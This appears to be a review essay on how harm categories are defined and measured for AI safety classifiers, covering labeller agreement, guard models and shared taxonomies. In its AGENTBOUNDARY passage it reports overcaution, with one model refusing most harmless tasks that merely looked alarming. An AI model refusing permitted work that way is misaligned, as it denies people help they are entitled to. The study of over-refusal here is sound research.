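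### Whether rules and examples fix the same boundary

Two methods can be equally accurate and still classify different posts as unsafe. The recall figures in the table are consistent with 24 of the random posts being unsafe. If so, Gemini caught 16 with rules and 16 with examples, but the two sets could share as few as eight posts.

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the boundary clearly moved. With rules, it caught about 14 of the 24 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 31 safe ones. With examples, it caught about 21 and wrongly flagged about 56. The F1 scores are almost identical because the extra false alarms offset the extra catches in the formula, but a platform may weigh these errors differently. One that sends flagged posts to human reviewers might prefer the examples, while one that deletes them automatically might prefer the rules.

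Majumdar and colleagues also compared the two methods post by post, using Gemma on the moderated posts. Gemma gave the same label under both methods 82.4% of the time. Many of the differences were between neighbouring categories. For example, 31 posts that Gemma called porn under the rules became "figurative", Bluesky's label for sexual cartoons and art, when it had examples instead. Gemma called another 27 posts safe under the rules but unsafe with examples. The human labellers had marked 22 of these safe, including one that told someone "You're going to hell". But the labellers had been following written definitions, so this shows that the rules better reproduced their reading of the policy, not that the examples put the boundary in the wrong place.

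Even when two models applied the same rules, they drew the boundary in different places. The researchers gave Gemma and another model, Qwen 3.5, the same full policy and asked them to quote the parts that supported their verdicts. One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma classified it as a threat, quoting the ban on promoting violence against individuals or groups. Qwen classified it as safe, quoting the protection for harsh or provocative political commentary. The policy contains both passages and doesn't clearly establish which takes priority.

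In some of these disagreements, one model's decision was better. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better on the moderated posts where the models differed. They preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time when Gemma chose "sexual" and Qwen chose "porn". The policy distinguishes suggestive images from explicit ones, so one model had often misapplied it. The two reviewers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases when Gemma chose "rude" and Qwen chose "safe". The policy allows harsh criticism but not insults without a constructive purpose, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an angry post about a politician has such a purpose.

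Classifying by rules and classifying by examples therefore give the same result for most posts but can give different results for borderline ones, where two readers of the same rule may also disagree. Closer agreement would not show that the boundary exists independently of Bluesky, because the rules and the examples both come from Bluesky's policy and its enforcement.

### Near misses and the facts that change the verdict

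A definition is most useful for the cases its readers would otherwise get wrong. "Fraud means deceiving people for money" is correct but doesn't help with a request to write a fake invoice, which could be for a scam or for training staff to recognise scams. A good definition should include harmful cases that look harmless, and the reverse. It should also state which facts would change the verdict.

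In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or databases. Their benchmark includes a category only if it comes with concrete facts that can change whether an otherwise similar action is permitted, a requirement they call "boundary discriminability". For fraud, these facts include who will receive the money and whether anyone authorised the transaction. For sexual content they include consent and age, and for copyright, ownership and licence.

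The researchers use these facts to write each task in four versions. One is openly harmful, one is harmful but looks routine, one is plainly harmless, and one is harmless but looks alarming. Suppose the task is to change the bank account where a company sends a supplier's payments. The routine-looking version might omit any confirmation from the supplier, while the alarming one might describe an urgent, secret transfer that the right people have approved. The versions share the same tools and mostly the same steps, so a failure on just one is unlikely to be due only to a lack of skill. Human reviewers checked 2,787 such sets of four, and the intended contrast between the two misleading versions passed 98% of their checks.

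GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the harmful tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the harmless ones that looked alarming. An uncensored version of Qwen 3.8 had the opposite problem, behaving safely on 66.4% of the harmful tasks and completing 90.2% of the harmless ones. An evaluator who tested only the harmful tasks would have concluded that GPT-5.5 could tell harmful from harmless almost perfectly, when it was often just being cautious.

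Whether a supplier confirmed a change of account is a question of fact, but somebody still has to decide that confirmation matters. That decision is easy for fraud, because a payment that the right people have knowingly approved usually deceives no one. It is harder for rudeness. Bluesky's detailed rules, as the researchers reconstructed them, depend on whether crude language attacks somebody, but a platform for schoolchildren could reasonably ban crude language either way.

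*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model from the company Astroware AI, applies a similar idea to training data. Its developers wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories, some harmful and some harmless, and paired each harmful one with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For arson, they list words that both sides share, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses that a model is most likely to mistake for arson, such as fire investigation. A model that learns to flag the word "accelerant" will get the harmless half of each pair wrong. The harmless counterpart covers a narrow range of content for chemical weapons and a wide range for fraud.

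The pairs are supposed to differ only in intent, but a guard model's only input is text, and an arsonist can claim to be investigating a fire. The developers partly address this by requiring that the harmless versions never seek operational detail. The level of detail can therefore also change the verdict, and it may be more reliable than stated intent for a system that can't check who is asking.

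HaloGuard's results also depend heavily on whose definition the evaluator uses. Its developers reviewed 1,420 cases where the model's verdict differed from a benchmark's label, judging each by their own policy. They classified 51.5% of these cases as benchmark mistakes, and 77% of those where the benchmark label was harmful and the model's verdict was safe. Correcting the labels they judged wrong reduced the smaller model's measured rate of missed harms from 9.5% to 3.1%.

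Some of the labels look like plain errors. It is hard to think of a useful policy that would forbid "Tell me a joke about men". Others are errors only under HaloGuard's policy. One prompt asks how to "stalk" photos on Facebook, and the developers count it as safe because looking at public photos is legal. An evaluator who wants to protect people from former partners could reasonably keep the benchmark's label.

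## What agreement between labellers shows

Researchers often take high agreement between labellers as a sign that a category is well drawn. How strong a sign it is depends on how they calculate agreement and what definitions the labellers used.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people judge whether each of 1,050 model replies complied with a malicious request. The totals they report imply this table:

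| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First labeller: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

The labellers agreed on 93 + 879 = 972 replies, or 92.6%. But two people who call most replies safe will often agree even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance, then

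κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The first labeller called 15.3% of the replies harmful and the second called 9.8% harmful. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "harmful" for 0.153 × 0.098 = 1.5% of replies and "safe" for 0.847 × 0.902 = 76.4%, so *p*ₑ is 0.779. Kappa is therefore (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or about 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

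Kappa depends on how common harmful items are. If both labellers had called half the replies harmful and still agreed on 92.6% of them, kappa would have been 0.85. This makes it risky to compare kappas from different test sets. The 0.813 that Majumdar and colleagues reported for ModerationBench, for example, comes from a set in which about 30% of the posts were unsafe. Looking only at flagged items can be more informative. At least one of the two labellers called 171 replies harmful, and both did so for 93 of those, or 54%.

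### How Senseval reached 95%

In the 1990s, low agreement between labellers threatened research on word sense disambiguation. Researchers needed correct answers to score their programs against, but people did not seem to agree on them. One psycholinguistic study had found average agreement of 68%. In another project, linguistics students relabelled part of a corpus that already had WordNet senses, and their labels matched the old ones only 57% of the time.

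Kilgarriff (1999), in *95% Replicability for Manual Word Sense Tagging*, objected that neither study had tried to find the highest agreement people could reach. To find this limit for Senseval, he and his colleagues hired professional lexicographers, whereas most earlier projects had used students. They used the dictionary from Hector, a project by Oxford University Press and the computer company Digital, which had long entries with many examples. The lexicographers could give a use more than one sense or mark it "unassignable", which they did less than 1% of the time. When the first two or three gave different labels, another lexicographer made the final decision.

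Kilgarriff then had lexicographers who had not seen the data repeat the whole process for four words, and compared the two final sets of labels.

| Word | Senses | Uses labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| generous | 6 | 227 | 88.7% |
| onion | 5 | 214 | 98.9% |
| sack | 12 | 260 | 99.4% |
| shake | 36 | 356 | 95.1% |
| All four | | 1,057 | 95.5% |

The number of senses does not explain the differences, since "shake" has six times as many as "generous". Kilgarriff found that labels usually differed where definitions were vague and overlapped. In "Give plants generous root space", "generous" could mean "abundant; copious". It could also mean "large in size; spacious", except that the dictionary restricts this sense to rooms and buildings. One set of labels had the first sense and the other had the second.

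The 95.5% figure compares two teams' labels after arbitration, so it doesn't measure how often two individuals would agree. It also includes partial credit for 240 uses where the two sets of labels partly matched. The labels did not match at all for only seven uses. If only identical labels counted, agreement would be about 77%. That is still well above 57%, although the two projects used different dictionaries and samples of words.

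### Why a sceptic about senses could get this result

Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000) wrote in *English Senseval* that the result validated the whole enterprise of word sense disambiguation. The agreement is consistent with Kilgarriff's view that senses depend on a purpose, because the lexicographers were all applying Hector's list. Similarly, two clerks can agree on the postcode of every house in a city, even though the post office could have drawn the boundaries differently.

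Kilgarriff had also expected agreement to depend on the list of senses. *SENSEVAL*, which he wrote before the results were in, describes a disagreement between computer scientists, who wanted to treat dictionary definitions as fixed, and people with experience of lexicography. The second group pointed out that most dictionaries explain meanings to readers and don't try to draw sharp lines between senses. They thought labellers would agree only if the sense inventory was "designed for the purpose", so they proposed letting labellers improve a dictionary entry as they worked, and even change its senses, if it didn't fit the citations.

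The SemCor team, whose corpus the students relabelled, had learned this from experience. They planned to leave WordNet unchanged, but labellers who couldn't make sense of a distinction chose between the senses arbitrarily. The team then gave labellers a way to report problems to WordNet's editors. In Hector, the lexicographers wrote the dictionary entries while they labelled the corpus.

An evaluator can do the same with harm categories, but if her team revises a definition until its members agree, their agreement is no longer a fair test of the definition. She needs new labellers and preferably new examples. Revision can also raise agreement by discarding something the team wanted to know. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team chose to label longer passages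 instead of single sentences to increase agreement. But a claim about a woman's sexual behaviour that came up three times in a passage then counted only once, even though repetition makes it more influential. Harvey and her co-authors also warn that labellers can agree because they all misunderstand a concept in the same way.

### Longer definitions of harm

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, took a similar approach to harm categories at Cisco. With help from AI, they wrote a detailed document for each category, which they call a constitution (the one for harassment has more than 300 lines). When models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, Berlin and Swanda treated this as a gap in the document and added a ruling. Replacing a one-paragraph definition with a constitution reduced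 disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on real chatbot conversations they had not used for these revisions.

They also gave the constitutions to human labellers and counted how often a group of three did not all agree on whether a user had harmful intent.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
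| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

Non-violent crime is a very broad category that includes copyright infringement, drug manufacturing and hacking. People often put a conversation only in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when it belonged in both. The low figures for hate speech are less impressive than they look because the conversations came from HarmBench, a benchmark with no hate speech category, so most were probably easy to rule out.

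The models agreed more under the constitutions largely because Berlin and Swanda had already settled the hard questions. They decided, for example, that abusive fiction without a real target doesn't count. Another company could make the opposite decision and get labels that are just as consistent.

### Fine categories and separate categories

Even clearly defined categories can overlap. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes an older dataset of 265,000 questions and answers, which people and AI labelled together using 19 harm categories. The team found it hard to choose categories that didn't overlap, and finer categories were harder to keep separate. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55. Labels for insults and discrimination also tended to appear together, as did those for privacy violations and cybercrime. A model trained on the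 dataset could tell safe answers from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy, but identified exactly the right categories only 71.3% of the time.

Merging economic and white-collar crime would remove one overlap, but evaluators then couldn't see whether a model handled one worse than the other. They could instead keep both categories and let an answer belong to both, as the Senseval lexicographers could give one use of a word more than one sense. The correlation alone doesn't show that labellers were confused, because it would also be high if everyone agreed that the same answers involved both crimes. Ji and colleagues report that their labellers were sometimes inconsistent, but they don't give agreement figures for each category, which would show where.

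### Graded judgments of harm

A choice between "safe" and "harmful" can hide how far apart two people's judgements are. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 asked how to traffic children across borders. To find borderline prompts, the researchers had a model write 11 versions of each prompt in AIR-Bench, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected mostly from the middle of the range.

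People disagreed most about prompts that the model had written to be moderately or fairly harmful. One of these asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Harm to children, self-harm and crime raised the ratings, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones. The raters' traits, including their politics, education and moral values, explained only 2%, or 7% counting combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

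Li and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is systematic. Their best evidence is that a person's ratings of some prompts help to predict their ratings of others. When GPT-4.1 was given someone's ratings of 100 of the prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Purely careless ratings would not produce this difference. But some of it may come from how people use the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything above 70 is easy to predict whatever her values are.

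The researchers also told people to rely on their own values and judgment, and gave them no definition of harm beyond the two examples. The study therefore shows how much people differ without a policy, and they might differ much less with one.

### Which harms people disagree about

Agreement varies between categories. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, two labellers with personal experience of disability judged each of 525 model replies. Kappa was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was 0.09 for replies to prompts about pity and glorification, and 0.18 for replies to prompts about ignoring a disability where it matters. These two low figures are imprecise because each is based on only about 30 replies.

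When rating the prompts themselves, the four labellers ranked the categories in almost the same order of harmfulness, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5. An evaluator who converted these ratings into "safe" and "harmful" could therefore find a lot of disagreement between people who largely agree on which categories are worse.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people rate model-generated images, favouring images that had divided earlier raters. In simulations, small panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that other raters passed, out of 450 in the "bias" category. Groups generally differed less on violent and sexually explicit images.

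Experts can disagree about physical dangers such as suicide, as well as about attitudes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session and then used eight five-point scales to rate 360 model replies to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD, though the difference was only 0.14 of a point.

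The lowest figure was for "boundaries", or how clearly a reply explained the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a score of 2. Of the 170 replies that a colleague scored 4, this psychiatrist scored 163 as 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said replies should state explicitly that they came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

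Expertise and shared instructions were therefore not enough to produce the agreement that Senseval achieved. The Hector lexicographers had written their entries while working through thousands of real uses, and the Senseval team had a procedure for settling differences. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of each score, but these evidently left unclear whether a reply had to include a statement that it came from an AI.

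### Carelessness, vague definitions and different values

To reduce disagreement between labellers, an evaluator needs to know what causes it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes: labellers may misunderstand the task or do it badly, the policy may be unclear, or labellers may have different values. The table shows what an evaluator could expect to see in each case.

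| Cause | Pattern in the labels | If the same person labels the items again | If the evaluator clarifies the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labelling | Errors on easy items as well as hard ones, often from a few people | Many labels change | Little improvement |
| Vague definition | Disagreement concentrated in one type of borderline case | Some labels change as people guess again | Disagreement falls |
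| Different values | The same people take the same side in related cases | Most labels stay the same | Labels may converge, but some people think the rule is wrong |

Researchers rarely ask people to label the same items twice, although it is a simple test. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, only 56 of which reported doing so.

Even without a second round, the size of the disagreements can suggest their cause. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), labellers judged prompts that a guard model had got wrong. Kappa was only 0.55, but labellers who disagreed usually differed by one step on a four-point scale. Random errors would have produced more large differences, so these labellers probably disagreed about where to put the boundary.

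The two labellers in Mishra and colleagues' study may also have used different thresholds. The first flagged 68 replies that the second did not, while the second flagged only ten that the first did not. Random errors by the first labeller could explain this imbalance, because most replies were safe and most errors would mark safe replies as harmful. But a language model judged the same replies, and the published totals imply that it flagged at least 45 of the 68, so the first labeller was probably applying a broader idea of harm. The figures don't show whether this came from the instructions or from the labeller's values.

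A consistent pattern can also come from a mistake. Oesterling and colleagues studied a dataset in which 123 people each judged 350 conversations. The instructions were to judge only the model's replies, but some people marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the model responded well. They might give the same labels a month later, so a second round would not necessarily reveal the error. An evaluator would have to look at which conversations they flagged, or ask them what they thought they were judging.

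The effects of vague definitions and different values are even harder to separate. Some labellers in the same dataset thought a reply was unsafe if the model changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful statement, and Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to an unclear policy. But they also describe a conversation in which a user insists that the Earth is flat and the model eventually asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe and older people tended to call it safe, which they treat as a difference in values. Both explanations may be right, because the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was acceptable, so people may have relied on their own views about how to deal with misinformation.

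Harvey and colleagues add that an item may not contain enough information for anyone to label it correctly. The request for a fake invoice is an example if nothing in it shows what the invoice is for. Better instructions can't supply that information, but they can include a rule for what labellers should do without it.

Mistaking the cause of low agreement can do harm. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of labellers, when unclear instructions or uninformative items were more likely causes. The opposite error is to keep rewriting a definition that labellers already understand but whose requirements they object to.

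An evaluator could remove most of the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries by giving a high score only to replies that say they come from an AI. The psychiatrists could apply this rule almost perfectly without changing their minds about what makes a good reply. Their agreement would show that the rule was clear. To find out whether telling people in distress that they are talking to an AI protects them, the evaluator would have to study what happens to people who are told.

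## How categories change with the policy, and what a shared standard offers

Labellers may agree only because they are following the same policy. Researchers can test how much the labels depend on that policy by relabelling the same examples under a different one.

### The same images under five policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a set of 62 image pairs. Each pair contains a harmful image from one of nine categories and a harmless twin, made with an image editor by changing only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the images under five policies, from the most permissive (L1) to the strictest (L5). No image violated L1, but 59% violated L5. Only half of the images are harmful originals, so some of the harmless twins must also violate L5.

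A picture of self-harm is acceptable under L1, which doesn't restrict content merely for being shocking, while a picture of a couple embracing is unacceptable under L5, the code of an imaginary theocracy. Piao and colleagues take such cases to show that there is no universal definition of safety. The experiment can't show this, because policies written to differ will produce different labels whether or not all of them are defensible. Gemini wrote all five policies, and the researchers wanted L1 and L5 to be counterintuitive. L5 forbids pictures of kissing and treats the ballot box as a symbol of rebellion. Even L4, which the researchers consider close to mainstream, bans images that question the state's right to govern. Someone who thinks harm is a matter of fact can reply that L5 is wrong to forbid pictures of kissing.

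The experiment is a better test of whether guard models follow the policy they receive. The researchers fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model that accepts images, each on a single policy, and tested every copy under all five. The table shows accuracy for L1, where every image is safe, and F1 scores for the other four policies, all out of 100.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
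|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

The copy trained on L1 labeled everything safe under every policy, presumably because its training data contained no unsafe examples. The copy trained on L4 is more informative, since it lost 12 points on L5. Piao and colleagues also report severe drops on L1 and L2 after training on L5, but most of that weakness was there from the start, because the original model was already poor at following unusual policies. It scored 70 on L5, below the 74 a system would get by flagging every image.

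Existing guard models had the same problem. QwenGuard-7B scored 85 on the benchmark for the taxonomy it was trained on, but averaged only 33 on SafeEditBench. Under L1 it flagged 84% of the images, although none broke the rules. The researchers' own method, which rewards a model for correct verdicts under a stated policy, averaged 49.4 at best, against 48.7 for the original model. Like the Llama Guard result from ModerationBench, these results suggest that a new policy in the prompt does not reliably replace the one a model learned in training.

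### Strict and loose benchmarks

Public benchmarks also label similar content differently, although nobody designed them to disagree. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba that sort text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. In strict mode, controversial text counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. The model's judgments are the same in both modes, so any difference in score comes from moving the boundary. These are the F1 scores of the largest version on five sets of prompts:

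| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

No single boundary suits all five. Qwen Team report an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard over seven benchmarks, using the better mode for each. With either mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a guard model with only one mode. Choosing the mode after seeing the scores inflates Qwen3Guard's average. But an operator who knows her own policy could choose the mode in advance, and the four-point difference is a rough estimate of how much that would improve the score.

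The benchmarks' labels differ more for prompts than for replies, and Qwen Team suggest a reason. Some designers let borderline prompts through because they expect the model to answer them safely, while others want to stop anything risky before it reaches the model. If this is right, it is good evidence that purposes can move a boundary while the task stays the same. Both groups sort prompts into safe and unsafe, and they may agree about how dangerous a particular prompt is, but they label it differently because one group relies more on the model to handle the risk. However, this is only Qwen Team's hypothesis, and they don't report asking the designers.

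The controversial label is also harder to interpret because of how they assigned it. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, making one stricter than the other by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the other half, and they called an example controversial if the two models disagreed on it. This finds examples near a model's own boundary between safe and unsafe. Reasonable policies will differ on some of these examples, but others may just be hard to understand.

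How much the choice of mode matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3Guard to grade three Arabic models. Counting controversial replies as unsafe more than doubled each model's failure rate, from 9.1% to 19.8% for the worst model, but left their order unchanged. An evaluator could therefore use either mode to rank the three models, but would have to choose one to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

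### Models that take the policy as input

One response to differing policies is to train a guard model to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The operator supplies a written policy with the text to be judged, and the model reasons from the policy to a label. The operator can therefore change the policy without retraining the model.

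OpenAI tested the two gpt-oss-safeguard models by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5, a much bigger general-purpose model, got 43.2%, and a model OpenAI uses internally got 52.2%.

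These figures understate how often a model is right about a single policy. If a model labels correctly under each policy with probability *a*, and its errors under different policies are independent, it will be right under all *k* policies with probability *a*ᵏ. A score of 46.3% would then correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, so an operator can't tell from the score how often the model would be right about her one policy.

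OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. Past decisions may contain information about the boundary that nobody has managed to write down, but they can also go out of date. For another test, OpenAI reused labeled examples it had published in 2022 and had to adapt one of its current policies to allow for later changes. Otherwise, a model could have been marked wrong for applying the newer rule correctly.

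### Four descriptions of a copyright rule

Models refuse some requests and answer others even when nobody gives them a policy. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four older models to describe their own rules for 45 categories of harmful request. Their answers about copyright infringement differed:

| Model | When it would help | Whether the framing of the request matters |
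|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Public-domain or licensed works, fair-use excerpts, factual details | Yes, a hypothetical might get general information |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Educational purposes, uncopyrightable material, or user has permission | No |
| Llama 3.3 | Evidence of permission, or a legitimate fair-use claim | No |
| o4-mini | Never | No |

Mittal classified each rule as absolute, conditional, or "adaptive", meaning it has conditions and also depends on framing. A fourth label covered answers too vague to test. All four models had the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories, and Mittal concludes that safety training does not converge on a shared policy.

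The low figure of five may reflect how each model tends to describe itself as much as any difference over particular harms. GPT-4.1 described most of its rules as adaptive, while DeepSeek and Llama described most of theirs as absolute. If each model had assigned its rule types to the categories at random, all four would still have matched in two or three. Mittal also used one of the four, DeepSeek-V3.1, to classify the rules, although GPT-4o gave the same classification 87% of the time.

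A model's behaviour can also differ from its stated rule. Llama 3.3 supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song to a user who had shown no evidence of permission. For requests to promote a religion, the stated rule for DeepSeek and Llama was to always refuse, while GPT-4.1's was adaptive. All three complied with nearly every request.

### Which verdicts stay the same

Some verdicts hardly depend on the policy. Mittal found that the models' rules mostly matched in categories with strong social consensus, and all four models' stated rule was to always refuse to help poison animals. Moving from strict to loose also made little difference to Qwen3Guard's results on HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts. The scores imply that the model labelled only about 3% of those prompts controversial.

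SafeEditBench's policies also overlap. L2 to L5 all forbid glorifying self-harm, even though L2 allows flag-burning as protest and L5 forbids any dissent from the "High Theocrat". L5 gives its own reason for the rule, that life is a divine gift. Gemini wrote both policies, so the overlap may only reflect what Gemini usually puts in a policy. It would be good evidence that the boundary does not depend on theL2 or L5 policy's aims if a liberal platform and a theocracy had reached the same rule separately.

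Operators can all agree that a request is harmful without putting it in the same category. Qwen3Guard's definition of sexual content mentions rape, incest and sexual slavery but not children. Alibaba surely doesn't intend its models to permit the sexual abuse of children, but its taxonomy has no separate category for it, while other taxonomies do. So even when nearly everyone agrees that a request is harmful, an evaluator may still have to choose which other requests to group with it.

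### The AILuminate hazards

With so many policies in use, several groups have tried to establish a common list of categories. The best-known is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that sorts prompts into 12 "hazards". *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an industry standard for assessing the risks of AI products. MLCommons publishes half of the benchmark's more than 24,000 prompts for practice and keeps the other half private, according to its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*.

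A working group chose the hazards through an open process. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) lists members from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, civil society representatives, and technical experts from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Some of these companies sell the kind of system the benchmark grades. The members' agreement on the categories was partly negotiated, though this doesn't make the categories wrong.

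AILuminate has an unusually explicit purpose, which is to give general-purpose chat systems a safety grade that organisations can use in their decisions. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) mentions AI purchasers who want to limit product risk. That may explain why the hazards include defamation and intellectual property, which could get a company sued. It may also explain why a reply that gives specialised advice on medicine, law or finance can count as safe if it tells the user to consult a professional. Such a disclaimer reduces a company's liability, but it may do little for someone who follows bad advice anyway.

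The table below compares the 12 hazards with three other taxonomies. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-category version of AILuminate for a guard model that can run on ordinary computers. Qwen3Guard has its own taxonomy, and *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) has five categories designed for Polish. For Qwen3Guard and Bielik Guard, the table gives the closest match, judging by the published definitions.

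| AILuminate hazard | Seven-category version | Qwen3Guard | Bielik Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Physical harm | Violent | Crime |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Physical harm | Violent | Crime |
| Non-violent crimes | Illicit acts | Non-violent illegal acts | Crime |
| Sex-related crimes | Sexual content | Sexual content or acts | Sexual content or crime |
| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual content | Sexual content or acts | Sexual content or crime |
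| Sexual content | Sexual content | Sexual content or acts | Sexual content |
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm |
| Hate speech | Hate and defamation | Unethical acts | Hate and aggression |
| Defamation | Hate and defamation | Unethical acts | None |
| Privacy | Sensitive information | Personal information | None |
| Intellectual property | Sensitive information | Copyright | None |
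| Specialised advice | Harmful advice | None | None |

Suicide and self-harm is the only subject with its own category in all four. da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept it separate despite having little training data for it, because its signals did not combine cleanly with those of any other hazard. This is some evidence that there is a real boundary around the subject, but not of where it lies. AILuminate and Bielik Guard include eating disorders, while Qwen3Guard's definition doesn't mention them.

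### Why use a common standard

The main argument for a standard is that results are hard to compare without one. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues say that verdicts under an ad hoc taxonomy cannot be compared across systems or cited. In their own work, they could not score several guard models directly against their categories because those models used different ones.

Qwen3Guard's results support the case for a shared standard. Guard models can all label text as safe or unsafe, whatever categories they use, so we can compare their scores. But on a benchmark with a permissive policy, a strict model will lose points for reasons unrelated to how well it understands the text. If everyone used the same categories and definitions, a difference in scores would be better evidence of a difference in skill.

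With so many existing taxonomies, it is also hard to know what an evaluation has missed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports more than 1,600 risks from 65 published frameworks, with the risks sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. An evaluator who compares her list with a broad shared one can at least see which subjects she has left out, even if she decides she doesn't need them.

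However, comparable results may still not measure what a buyer needs. Wróbel and colleagues wanted to filter Polish text, and included vulgar language as a category, although it is not an AILuminate hazard. They left out disinformation and copyright, partly because a short text often doesn't contain enough information to judge them. Of the real prompts from Polish users that their smaller model flagged, 78% were harmful, compared with 32% for an earlier Polish guard model that used categories based on Llama Guard's. This doesn't prove that their five categories are better, because the models also had different training data. But a buyer with Polish users would have reason to prefer the newer model even if its results were harder to compare with those of other systems.

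Wróbel and colleagues also let users of their model choose how strict to be after it has been trained. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 texts, and the researchers trained the model on the percentage of volunteers who put each text in each category. A user can then decide whether 40% or 80% is enough. Users can't add a category in the same way, because the volunteers rated texts against only five. Their ratings can't show, for example, how many people would have called a text defamatory.

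### What gets lost in translation between taxonomies

Evaluators could keep their own categories and translate their results into a shared standard instead of agreeing on one list. This works well when translating a narrow category into a broader one, but not in reverse. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues can count every example of child sexual exploitation as "sexual content", but when their model flags something as sexual content, the label alone doesn't show whether it is legal erotica or child abuse. They call their mapping "lossy but consistent". It is a reasonable compromise for their purpose, since they had too little public data to train separate categories for child sexual exploitation or weapons. For a children's charity, losing the distinction between erotica and abuse would make the result almost useless.

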